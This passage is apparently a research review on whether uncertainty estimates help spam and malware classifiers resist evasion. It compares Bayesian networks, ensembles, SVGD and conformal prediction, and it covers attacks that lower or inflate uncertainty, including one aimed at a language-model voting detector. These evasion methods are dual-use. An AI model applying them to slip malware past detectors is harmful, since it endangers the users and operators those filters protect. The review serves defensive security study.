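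One version guarantees that if an account has a spam probability of at least 98%, changing any single feature that is easy to alter cannot make the classifier label it legitimate. This is stronger than the GP bound in one respect, because even a low-confidence "legitimate" verdict counts as a failure, but it does not cover changes to features that are harder to alter. This version caught 86.1% of spam accounts and wrongly flagged 2.6% of legitimate ones, compared with 87.0% and 2.3% for ordinary decision trees. A version with five guarantees caught 81.6% and wrongly flagged 2.4%. Training on the Twitter accounts typically took 29 hours, compared with a minute for the ordinary trees.

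*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) applied the idea of protecting confident verdicts to neural networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) required both the original and the changed verdict to be confident, as the GP bound does. For a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor readings between −1 and 1, the method proved in 11 seconds that changing every reading by up to 0.01 cannot turn one verdict above 90% confidence into a different one above 90%. When the second verdict could have any confidence, the proof did not finish in two hours. These guarantees cover tiny changes to all the inputs, so they don't apply to a spammer who changes two features a great deal.

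## Do neural detectors with uncertainty estimates resist evasion better?

Malware researchers who want uncertainty estimates now mostly get them from neural networks. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) explains the limits of GPs. A full GP can learn from a few thousand examples at most, and a simple kernel such as the RBF cannot learn useful features. The RBF compares two files by the distance between their vectors, so an irrelevant feature counts as much as an informative one. A neural network learns which combinations of features matter and can train on more than 100,000 apps.

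Studies disagree about whether the switch helped against evasion. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples* that predictive uncertainty could not be used to detect adversarial examples. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) concluded the opposite in *Bayesian Learned Models Can Detect Adversarial Malware For Free*. The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest, and neither describes an attack designed to lower the uncertainty score.

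### Where a network's uncertainty comes from

One way to get an uncertainty estimate from a network is to put a GP on its last layer. The network turns the input x into a short vector h(x), and a GP with inducing points classifies that vector, so the kernel becomes k(h(x), h(x′)). Training adjusts the network and the GP together. The latent variance then measures distance between learned features. This could be a weakness, because if the network maps an altered file to nearly the same vector as a benign file, the variance will be low however much the two files differ.

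The other methods make several predictions for each input and measure how much those predictions differ. A BNN fitted by *variational inference* learns a mean and a spread for each weight and draws new weights for each prediction. *Dropout sampling* trains one network and switches off a random part of it for each prediction. An *ensemble* is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Li and colleagues used ten predictions per app, as did Doan and colleagues.

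### Mutual information with two networks

Gal and Smith's proof used mutual information, which is how much an input's label would reveal about which weights are right. With n networks, one can estimate it from their predicted probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and the average p̄:

I = H(p̄) − (1/n) · Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

H is again the entropy. The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction, or *predictive entropy*. The second is the uncertainty of each network on its own. The difference comes from disagreement between the networks.

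| Malware probabilities from two networks | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| 0.02 and 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0 |

In the first row, both networks give the file a probability near one half. In the second, one gives a fairly high probability and the other a fairly low one, which suggests that the training data contain little information about files of this kind. The average is one half in both rows, and only the mutual information differs. The latent variance made a similar distinction in the one-feature filter.

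An attacker wants the result in the third row, where both networks confidently call the file benign. If the file is malware, neither measure gives any warning.

### A Gaussian process on the last layer

Bradshaw and colleagues tested the hybrid of a network and a GP only on images, mostly MNIST handwritten digits. Their GP used 100 inducing points so that it could learn from 55,000 images. On unaltered digits, the hybrid was about as accurate as an ordinary network (99.3% against 99.0%).

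Under the fast gradient sign method, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly than the ordinary network's. But the hybrid made more errors on images crafted for the ordinary network than on images crafted for itself. Results from the direct attack therefore understate the hybrid's vulnerability, as with GPFGS on Spambase. On the images transferred from the ordinary network, the hybrid did about as well as a deeper network without a GP.

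The hybrid's predictive entropy rose towards its maximum as the changes grew, so large changes were easy to notice. The Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, which looks for small changes, still fooled the hybrid on 619 of 1,000 digits, but it needed larger changes than it did against the ordinary network. Bradshaw and colleagues had to adapt the attack because it normally uses scores that the hybrid does not produce, and this may explain some of its failures.

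The clearest benefit appeared under dataset shift, where the hybrid was no more accurate than the ordinary network but was much less confident in its mistakes. On photographs of house numbers, the hybrid trained on MNIST recognised 27.6% of the digits and the ordinary network 30.4%. The hybrid gave the right digit an average log probability of −2.15, compared with −4.69 for the network and −2.30 for a uniform guess across all ten digits.

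### Twenty-four Android detectors

Li and colleagues combined four neural detectors with six ways of producing probabilities: an unmodified network, a network with rescaled outputs, dropout sampling, variational inference, an ensemble and a weighted ensemble. They trained all 24 combinations on Drebin, and each was more than 98% accurate on Drebin apps held back for testing.

Uncertainty estimation helped under dataset shift, but not consistently. One test used 12,723 apps from another source, 97% of them malicious. DeepDrebin, a network that reads the binary Drebin features, labelled 64.0% of these apps correctly without modification and 82.7% with variational inference. Variational inference reduced the accuracy of a second detector, MultimodalNN, from 69.0% to 58.2%. The unmodified networks often assigned zero uncertainty to unfamiliar apps. The Bayesian and ensemble versions did so less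 often, and discarding their most uncertain verdicts generally raised accuracy on the rest.

Changes over time were harder for the detectors to handle. Li and colleagues trained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on each month of 2015 and 2016. The most robust combination reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on malware and on benign apps) of only about 80%. Most versions also remained confident about most of the newer apps. Li and colleagues conclude that calibrated detectors cannot cope effectively with this kind of shift, which is less optimistic than their abstract.

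Under evasion, the uncertainty estimates failed completely for two of the four detectors. Li and colleagues crafted changes against a substitute for DeepDrebin, with 160 neurons per layer instead of 200, and applied them to about 1,100 real malicious apps. One attack combined several gradient methods, including one that adds the kernel density term Biggio and colleagues introduced to pull a file towards benign examples. The other attack, called mimicry, makes malware resemble benign apps. The ranges in the table cover the six ways of producing probabilities.

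| Detector | Input | Malware caught, no attack | Combined gradient attack | Mimicry attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Drebin features | 96.0–96.6% | 0% | 64.6–69.9% |
| MultimodalNN | Five kinds of features | 96.8–97.8% | 0% | 84.3–89.6% |
| DeepDroid | Sequence of machine instructions | 87.3–95.0% | 84.0–93.6% | 82.0–92.8% |
| Droidetec | Sequence of system calls | 98.1–99.2% | 66.0–80.9% | 88.8–96.2% |

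Using different input features protected DeepDroid better than any uncertainty estimate protected DeepDrebin. The attack had concentrated on features that DeepDroid does not use. An attacker who built a substitute model for DeepDroid might do better, but Li and colleagues found no effective way to craft real apps that evade it.

The errors on DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN also show that withholding uncertain verdicts would not have helped. For each app, the squared error is (1 − p)², where p is the predicted probability of malware. Under the gradient attack, this error averaged 1.000 with dropout, variational inference and both kinds of ensemble, which is possible only if p was close to zero for practically every app. Because p is the average of the probabilities given by the networks in a group, every network must have given a probability close to zero. Their agreement means that the mutual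 information was also close to zero, so these apps belong in the third row of the earlier table.

### Bayesian detectors that noticed altered malware

Doan and colleagues assume that attackers change malware as little as they can, because careless changes break it. They therefore expect the altered file to fall in a region with few training examples, where networks that fit the same data can still disagree. They tested this on about 152,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, 15,000 of them malicious.

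Besides dropout, variational inference and an ensemble, they used *Stein variational gradient descent* (SVGD), which trains ten networks together and pushes them apart. If θᵢ stands for all the weights of network i, each training step makes the change

θᵢ ← θᵢ − (ε/n) · Σⱼ [ k(θⱼ, θᵢ) · ∇loss(θⱼ) − γ · ∇k(θⱼ, θᵢ) ]

where both slopes are with respect to θⱼ. The kernel k is the RBF kernel, but here it compares the weights of two networks instead of two inputs. The first term moves each network in a direction that reduces the error, with similar networks sharing information. The second moves it away from the others, and γ sets the strength of this repulsion. The aim is ten networks that all fit the training data but differ elsewhere.

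Doan and colleagues measured detection with the *area under the curve* (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of altered malware has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen benign app. Guessing gives 50%, and an AUC below 50% means that the altered malware usually has the lower score.

Doan and colleagues applied one attack, which Pierazzi and colleagues had developed for real apps, to more than 4,600 malicious apps. The other attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), follows the slope in many small steps and here changed only the feature vectors. The budget limits the total change, which for features of 0 or 1 is the number of features changed. The scores are mutual information, except for the ordinary network, which provides only predictive entropy.

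| Detector | Real apps, budget 30 | Real apps, budget 90 | Feature vectors, budget 30 | Feature vectors, budget 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.6% | 52.7% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| Dropout | 67.9% | 63.1% | 17.7% | 15.9% |
| Variational BNN | 76.6% | 74.7% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| Ensemble | 93.8% | 89.2% | 74.5% | 54.3% |
| SVGD | 98.5% | 97.3% | 97.6% | 97.9% |

SVGD held up under both attacks, while dropout and the variational BNN did far worse than chance under PGD. Using predictive entropy instead of mutual information changed SVGD's results by less than one percentage point, so the training method mattered much more than the choice of score.

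The results extended to PDFs and Windows programs, though less strongly for PDFs. On a collection of about 17,000 clean and 12,000 malicious PDFs, SVGD's AUC was 82.1% with an attack budget of 7 and 92.6% with a budget of 8, compared with 73.7% and 76.2% for the ensemble. For Windows, Doan and colleagues used 1,001 working malicious programs that other researchers had altered with a method that won an evasion contest, and report results consistent with those on Android.

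The claim that this protection has no drawbacks is nearly right about accuracy. On unaltered apps, SVGD's AUC for telling malware from benign apps was 95.5%, compared with 96.4% for the ordinary network. But the detector has to train and run ten networks instead of one.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree much less about the models they both tested. Both found that strong gradient attacks defeat dropout and variational inference. Ensembles caught nothing in the worst test by Li and colleagues and had an AUC of 54–75% under PGD in the later study. The main remaining disagreement is over SVGD, which Li and colleagues did not test.

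The choice of uncertainty measure does not explain the gap. Li and colleagues computed the average KL divergence between each network's prediction and the average prediction. For networks with equal weight, this is the same quantity as the mutual information:

(1/n) · Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/n) · Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

The attacks may explain part of this. An attack that stops soon after crossing the decision boundary leaves the file close to the boundary, where networks are likely to disagree. The combined gradient attack went much further and pushed the malware probability almost to zero. Its density term may also have moved the apps towards benign ones, where uncertainty should be low. But PGD was not a weak attack, since it made three of the five detectors more certain about altered malware than about benign apps.

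Neither group describes an attack on the uncertainty score, and the results from Doan and colleagues suggest that their attacks were far from the worst case for it. An attacker who may change 90 features can also change only 30, so the best possible attack cannot become easier to detect as the budget grows. Yet SVGD's AUC rose slightly with the budget under PGD, and every detector's AUC rose with it under two other feature-space attacks. In one of these, the variational BNN's AUC went from 85.5% with a budget of 5 to 98.4% with a budget of 15, so an attacker trying to evade the uncertainty score would have stopped at 5.

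Doan and colleagues credit SVGD's success to a better approximation of the exact Bayesian answer, which gives more varied networks. As evidence, they report that SVGD's networks varied most in their predictions on the altered apps. They again measured variation as the average KL divergence from the average prediction, which equals the mutual information they had already used to detect those apps, so the comparison restates the result without explaining it. Feng and colleagues' attacks on near-exact HMC networks provide better evidence. Those networks kept some ability to detect altered digits but not altered pictures of clothing, so a better approximation seems to help only sometimes.

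The studies also use different metrics. Li and colleagues give the share of malware caught, while an AUC averages that share over every possible false-alarm rate. Suppose 3% of benign apps get higher uncertainty scores than all the altered malware, and the other 97% get lower ones. The AUC is then 97%, but a filter allowed to flag only 1% of benign apps would catch none of the altered malware. The real scores are probably not distributed this way, but the AUC alone cannot rule it out.

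The best evidence for pessimism is the 2021 study, in which an attacker who knew neither the target network's weights nor its uncertainty score, and who worked with real apps, still left two of the four detectors with no useful signal. Someone who knew about the score could do at least as well. The best evidence for optimism is that SVGD did well against every Android attack that Doan and colleagues tried, including one on working apps, although PGD had overwhelmed simpler Bayesian methods on the same data. Doan and colleagues claim only that uncertainty makes a detector harder to attack than a single network, not that it is a strong defence on its own, and their results support this for the attacks they used. A useful next test would be to run the 2021 study's combined gradient attack against SVGD.

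### Reversing doubtful verdicts

*MalCertain* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) estimates uncertainty with nine measures of disagreement between networks. A second classifier learns from these measures to predict when the main detector is likely to be wrong. If it predicts an error, the system reverses the verdict instead of withholding it.

On malware from an unfamiliar source, this raised DeepDrebin's accuracy from 71.2% to 88.1%. The second classifier flagged 793 of DeepDrebin's verdicts, including 734 of its 1,151 errors. But the system had also learned from extra labelled apps. When Li, Xu and colleagues added those apps to DeepDrebin's training data and retrained it, it reached 83.7%, so the uncertainty measures added about four percentage points.

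On their own, DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN detected none of 800 malicious apps altered as adversarial examples. With MultimodalNN, the corrected system caught 94.4% when the second classifier was an SVM but 2.1% when it was a random forest, although both learned from the same measures. With DeepDrebin, the best result was 25.9%. Because all 800 apps were malicious, the test could not measure false alarms, and a rule that reversed every "benign" verdict would have scored 100%. The attacks also targeted other networks, not the corrected system.

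### Attackers who know about the second score

Some newer tests give the attacker full knowledge of a detector's second score. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) did this for Android malware in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. Several of the defences they attacked pair a malware classifier with a separate score that flags suspicious inputs. To succeed, the altered vector x′ has to meet two conditions:

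classifier's verdict on x′ = benign, and suspicion score(x′) ≤ τ

where τ is the defender's threshold. These are much the same conditions as in the HCLU problem, with a learned score in place of the latent variance. The attack combines the classifier's error and the suspicion score into one quantity and searches for the balance between them that needs the fewest changes.

Against four defences with a suspicion score, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, and every time with 20. One of the four, KDE, uses a kernel density estimate, which is conceptually similar to a GP's variance. None of the defences was Bayesian, and Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed feature vectors rather than real apps, so the result does not carry over directly to SVGD.

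The results for PAD-SMA, the strongest defence in the study, show that testing against a fixed list of attacks can overstate robustness. In earlier tests, PAD-SMA kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. The new attack evaded it 36% of the time with fewer than 10 changed features, 90% with up to 50, and 95% with no limit.

Part of the difference comes from rounding. Gradient attacks produce fractions, which the attacker has to round to 0 or 1. With the best of the usual rounding methods, a Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded against an ordinary network 49% of the time. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi chose more carefully which changes to keep, the same attack succeeded every time. A detector that uses binary features can therefore look robust because rounding weakened the attack.

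An attacker could use mutual information as the second score. Both p̄ and I are smooth functions of the ten networks' outputs, so someone who knows the networks can calculate which changes would lower each score. Related attacks have worked on other Bayesian models. HCLU examples crafted on a GP fooled a BNN, and PGD+ lowered the uncertainty of several kinds of BNN. In experiments by Arce and colleagues, an L2 change of 0.5 nearly erased the difference in predictive entropy between digits, which their variational BNN was trained on, and letters, which it was not. SVGD may be harder to fool because the attacker has to fool ten networks that training has pushed apart. How much harder depends on whether any small change fools all ten at once, which cannot be tested with attacks that ignore mutual information.

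### Recent detectors, including language models

*A Novel Active Learning Approach to Label One Million Unknown Malware Variants* (2025) uses Bayesian neural networks and reports lower uncertainty with high accuracy. Lower uncertainty is useful for labelling, but uncertainty can expose evasion only if it stays high on altered files. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) examines whether one network with an uncertainty estimate could replace a more computationally demanding ensemble. Its hypothesis is that ensembles are better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones when the data change.

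Karbab (2026) applies the ensemble idea to language models in *Quantifiable Uncertainty*. The system, MAGMA, breaks a Windows program into functions and looks up similar ones in a database of labelled code. It then gets a verdict from each of five copies of the same language model. The copies have the same weights and instructions, so their verdicts differ only because word selection is partly random. MAGMA withholds a verdict if the entropy of the votes, a measure of their disagreement, is too high.

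With five votes, the entropy has only three possible values: 0 if all agree, 0.72 for a four-to-one split and 0.97 for three to two. The default threshold of 0.80 therefore catches only three-to-two splits. On test files newer than those in the database, MAGMA was 98.4% accurate, against 94.2% for MalConv, a network that reads raw bytes. The average vote entropy was 0.12–0.14 for correct verdicts and 0.82–0.86 for wrong ones, so disagreement among the votes was a good sign of error on these files. MAGMA took about 42 seconds per file, and MalConv took 0.3 seconds.

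Most of the accuracy came from the database. Looking up similar functions without a language model gave 95.8%, while the language model without the database gave 79.7%.

The attackers Karbab describes include one who disguises malware while keeping the votes from conflicting, which is the adaptive attack that matters most here. The paper claims a 4.2-point gain in accuracy "against evasion attempts", but 4.2 points is also MAGMA's margin over MalConv on the ordinary test files. Those files test MAGMA on newer malware, not on malware altered to win a unanimous vote. MAGMA's five copies of one model probably share most of their weaknesses, so a disguise that reliably evades one copy would tend to evade the other four. The copies differ only by chance, whereas SVGD trains its networks to differ.

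## What does it cost to withhold uncertain verdicts?

When a filter withholds a verdict, someone or something else has to decide what happens to the file. An analyst can inspect it, a sandbox can run it in isolation and record what it does, or the system can quarantine it until another scanner has checked it. All of these take time. Most of the files that arrive are harmless, so withholding verdicts on even a small share of them can create more work than the operator can handle.

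### The size of the review queue

Suppose a filter checks a million files a day, and 92.5% of them are benign, the same share as in the Hidost PDF collection. A rule that withholds verdicts on 5% of benign files would send 925,000 × 0.05 = 46,250 of them to review each day. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, that an analyst spends five minutes on each file and works eight hours a day.

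| Benign files withheld | Harmless files to review each day | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46,250 | 482 |
| 1% | 9,250 | 96 |
| 0.1% | 925 | 10 |
| 0.001% | 9 | Less than one |

An automatic second check costs less. Karbab's language-model detector took 42 seconds per file. At that speed, 46,250 files a day would occupy about 23 machines around the clock, while 925 files would occupy one machine for 11 hours. When Grosse and colleagues applied the 95% rule to their GP, they withheld verdicts on 11% of unaltered PDF files, which would be 110,000 files a day.

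The Hidost mix also overstates the share of the queue that would be malware in practice. Benign files on a network tend to outnumber malicious ones by 80 to 1, according to Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021) in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. At that ratio, a million files include about 12,300 malicious ones. If the classifier misses 5% of these, and the rule withholds every missed file along with 5% of benign files, reviewers find about 617 malicious files among 49,400 harmless ones, or one in 81. If the rule still withheld every missed file but only 0.1% of benign files, more than a third of the queue would be malware.

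### Detection when false alarms must be rare

Antivirus systems in production usually have to keep false alarms at or below 0.1% of benign files, and preferably 0.001%. Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier malware studies had measured performance at such rates incorrectly or had not explained their method. The usual mistake was to set the alarm threshold using the test files themselves, which guarantees the intended false-alarm rate on those files. An operator has to set the threshold using past files, and the rate on new files may differ. Correcting this mistake changed the measured detection rate by more than 30% in some cases.

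Measuring low rates also takes a lot of test data. As a rule of thumb, Nguyen and colleagues distrust a result if the number of test files times the target rate is below 100. For a target of 0.1%, the product is about 22 for the Hidost test set in the 2017 GP experiments and 1.4 for the Spambase one. Those experiments therefore cannot show how a GP would perform at the rates antivirus companies need.

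Nguyen and colleagues used a collection of 20 million Windows files from the security company Sophos. They averaged the predictions of five neural networks that differed only in their random starting point, and then adjusted the average for uncertainty:

adjusted score = p̄ + a · I + b · E

Here p̄ is the average malware probability, I is the mutual information, and E is the average entropy of the networks' individual predictions. A search on past files sets a and b to catch the most malware at the target false-alarm rate. Every file still gets a verdict, so this use of uncertainty doesn't create a review queue. The table gives the share of malware caught by the networks and by a similar group of five decision-tree models.

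| Target false-alarm rate | Networks, average only | Networks, adjusted | Trees, average only | Trees, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 80.6% | 81.3% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 94.7% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 90.4% | 23.0% | 23.5% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 9.9% | 10.1% |

At the strictest target, a single network would be expected to catch 69% of the malware. Averaging five networks raised this to 80.2%, and the uncertainty adjustment added only 0.2 percentage points. That gain is hard to interpret because false alarms also rose, from 12 to 15 among 2.8 million benign files by the reported rates, and a slightly looser threshold would also have caught more malware. By the researchers' rule of thumb, the test set is too small for a target of 0.001%, since multiplying its size by the target gives only 42.

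The adjustment was more useful for keeping the trees close to their target false-alarm rate. At a target of 0.1%, they flagged 0.149% of benign files without the adjustment and 0.109% with it. On the million-file stream, that is about 375 fewer false alarms a day.

Uncertainty may also help analysts choose which files to review. In a second collection, 363 of the 200,000 test files belonged to malware families absent from the training data. Two of the three models tended to give these files higher uncertainty than malware from known families. But the files from new families are so rare that an analyst who found all 363 by reviewing the 2,000 most uncertain files would still spend more than four fifths of those reviews on other files.

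### Right verdicts withheld to catch wrong ones

*Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (December 2025) counts how many right and wrong verdicts different rules withhold. One of its detectors combines decision trees with ten neural networks and withholds any verdict whose probability is too close to one half. On 310,000 test files that resembled the training data, the detector made 1,496 errors. The rule withheld 1,400 of them, which cut the error rate from 0.48% of all verdicts to 0.03% of the remaining ones.

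The rule also withheld 27,478 correct verdicts, about 20 for every wrong verdict it withheld. It withheld verdicts on 11% of the benign files, which would be about 105,000 files a day on the million-file stream.

The size of the queue is partly a result of how the researchers chose the threshold. They maximised the harmonic mean of the percentage of right verdicts accepted and the percentage of wrong verdicts withheld. When the two percentages are similar, a point of each has about the same weight, even though one point is 3,085 files for the right verdicts and only 15 for the wrong ones. An operator with a small review team would want a threshold that takes the number of files into account. An earlier method that the study describes does this by capping the share withheld, for example at 15%, though that would still be 150,000 files a day.

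### Calibrating error rates on past data

*Conformal prediction* is a more principled way to set the threshold. The operator chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method uses past examples to set how strong the evidence must be for a verdict. In *Android Malware Detection with Unbiased Confidence Guarantees*, Papadopoulos, Georgiou and colleagues (2023) applied it to 1,866 malicious and 4,816 benign apps. They ran each app on a real phone with simulated touches and recorded its effect on memory, processor and network use.

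The method sets aside some labelled apps as a *calibration set* and trains a classifier on the rest. Each calibration app then gets a *nonconformity score*, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the app's true label. A high score means that the app looks unlike others with its label. For a new app, the method tries both labels in turn. If the new app's score under a label is s, the *p-value* of that label is

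p = (calibration apps with that label that score s or more, plus 1) / (calibration apps with that label, plus 1)

The method rules out any label whose p-value is no higher than the chosen error rate. If one label remains, that label is the verdict. If both remain, the method in effect abstains.

Suppose there are 99 malicious and 899 benign calibration apps, as in one of the experiments, and the error rate is 5%. The classifier gives a new app a malware probability of 0.30, so its score is 0.70 as malware and 0.30 as a benign app. If 7 of the malicious apps score at least 0.70, the p-value for malware is 8/100 = 0.08. If 269 of the benign apps score at least 0.30, the p-value for benign is 270/900 = 0.30. Both p-values are above 0.05, so neither label can be ruled out. If only 3 malicious apps had scored at least 0.70, the p-value for malware would have been 0.04 and the verdict would have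 been benign.

The guarantee comes from how the scores rank. If a new malicious app is like the 99 in the calibration set, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. The method wrongly rules out malware only when the app's score is among the five highest, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. The same reasoning applies separately to benign apps, so the guarantee holds for each class rather than only on average across both.

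This guarantee limits the errors but not the number of abstentions. The table uses one of the two best sets of measurements, with a training set that was 25% malicious. The last column applies the results to the benign files in the million-file stream.

| Allowed error rate | Average number of labels left per benign app | Benign apps with both labels left | Harmless files to review each day |
|---|---|---|---|
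| 5% | 1.55 | At least 55% | 508,000 |
| 10% | 1.35 | At least 35% | 326,000 |
| 15% | 1.20 | At least 20% | 188,000 |
| 20% | 1.08 | At least 8% | 74,000 |

The queue is so long because the classifier is weak. When it had to choose one label for every app, it was right only 77% of the time. A better classifier would leave fewer apps with both labels, but the method would still need more calibration data to reach the false-alarm rates that antivirus companies want. With 899 benign calibration apps, the p-value for benign cannot fall below 1/900, or 0.11%. At an allowed error rate of 0.1%, the method could never rule out "benign", so it would never flag an app as malware.

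Conformal rules can also withhold more correct verdicts than simpler rules do. In one comparison in the Windows study, with training and test files from the same collection, a conformal rule withheld 23,947 correct verdicts and accepted 200 wrong ones. A plain probability threshold on the same detector withheld 7,661 correct verdicts and accepted 209 wrong ones.

### When new files do not resemble the old

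The argument about ranks requires *exchangeability*: every ordering of the new app and the calibration apps must be equally likely. An attacker who designs an app to fool the classifier breaks this assumption. Suppose the attacker changes a malicious app until the classifier gives it a malware probability of 0.02. Its score as malware is then 0.98. If none of the 99 known malicious apps scored that high, the p-value is 1/100, and the method rules out malware.

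The method worked as designed, but the 5% limit doesn't apply to this app, because the attacker chose it for its unusual score. If every malicious app arrived in this form, the method could miss all of them. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not test such an attack, but the failure follows from the assumption.

Dataset shift can break the assumption without an attacker. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* trained a detector on a general collection of programs, then tested conformal rules on *packed* programs, whose code had been compressed or disguised. A rule based on predicted probabilities accepted 22.8% of the wrong verdicts, compared with about 7% for a rule of this kind without the shift. Using the disagreement and entropy of the ten networks as the nonconformity score reduced the share accepted under the shift to 16%.

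### Attackers who raise uncertainty

An attacker can also overload the review queue. Suppose a rule withholds 0.1% of benign files, usually 925 a day, and the operator can review 1,000 files a day. If the attacker submits another 10,000 files that are harmless but unusual, the reviewers can check only about 9% of the queue. The operator then has to release files unchecked or loosen the rule, either of which could let malware through, or block all the unchecked files, which would also stop legitimate ones.

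Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call this an *underconfidence attack* and classify it as a threat to a system's availability. For an input x and a limit ε on the size of the change δ, the attacker solves

maximise uncertainty(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Replacing "maximise" with "minimise" gives the opposite attack, which hides uncertain inputs from review. The 2023 experiments tested only that second version.

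Raising a GP's variance should be easy, because almost any large move away from the training data does it. Grosse and colleagues' rule withheld one whole set of altered emails that the GP had labelled correctly, although nobody had designed them to fill a queue. Filling the queue with harmless files may be easier than evasion, because the attacker doesn't have to preserve a malicious function or keep the changes small.

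Most of the direct evidence comes from images. Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, attacked the order in which a classifier ranks its predictions by confidence. Their attack leaves every label unchanged, so an operator who monitors accuracy would notice nothing. If κ(x) is the classifier's confidence in its label, the altered image is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the label is right

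x′ = x + ε · sign(∇κ(x)) if the label is wrong

The attack makes right answers less confident and wrong ones more confident without changing the labels. If a step would change the label, the attack halves ε and tries again. In a white-box test on photographs, the attack changed each colour value by at most 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the 20% of answers in which one network was most confident were then wrong, although its overall accuracy was still 77.7%.

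The attack also worked on a network trained with a built-in reject option, which classified 77.8% of the images in a smaller dataset. The attack raised the error rate on the images the network classified from 0.67% to 8.29%. Without rejection, the network was wrong on 6.46% of all images, so under attack the reject option was worse than rejecting images at random.

Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker needs to know the right label, or have a good way to guess it, to choose the direction of each change. Malware writers would meet this requirement because they know which of their own files are malicious. But the image attack also assumes that the attacker can alter other people's files, which malware writers normally can't do, so they would have to create the harmless files in the flood themselves.

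### Does adversarial training help?

*Adversarial training* generates attacked inputs during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv tried their attack on a network trained this way and found that the training gave no significant protection. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 adversarially trained image classifiers with attacks that raised and lowered uncertainty.

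They measured the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could produce for each image. For the 15 classifiers with ten classes, the average gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.92, apart from one result they considered unreliable. The entropy of a ten-class prediction is at most 2.30, so the attacks could still move it across 15–40% of the scale.

Ledda and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-class model. If the true probability of a class is z and an attack can shift the prediction by β, adversarial training leads to a prediction of

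z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.95 and β = 0.1, the prediction is 0.86. The classifier is less confident to begin with, so an attacker has to raise its confidence further to make it look certain. Raising its uncertainty is also harder, because entropy is highest at the decision boundary and adversarial training makes that boundary harder to reach. But if the operator keeps the old threshold, the lower confidence will also make the filter withhold more harmless files, even when nobody is attacking it.

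The two studies measure different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. A classifier can have a narrow range of uncertainty and still be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones. The 2024 comparison also includes no ordinary classifier tested under the same attacks, so it cannot show how much of the robustness came from adversarial training.

It is also unclear how well either result applies to spam and malware. The image attacks rely on tiny changes to every pixel, but binary PDF features can't change by tiny amounts. Adversarial training prepares a model for changes within a fixed limit, but an attacker flooding a review queue with harmless files can make them as unusual as they like.
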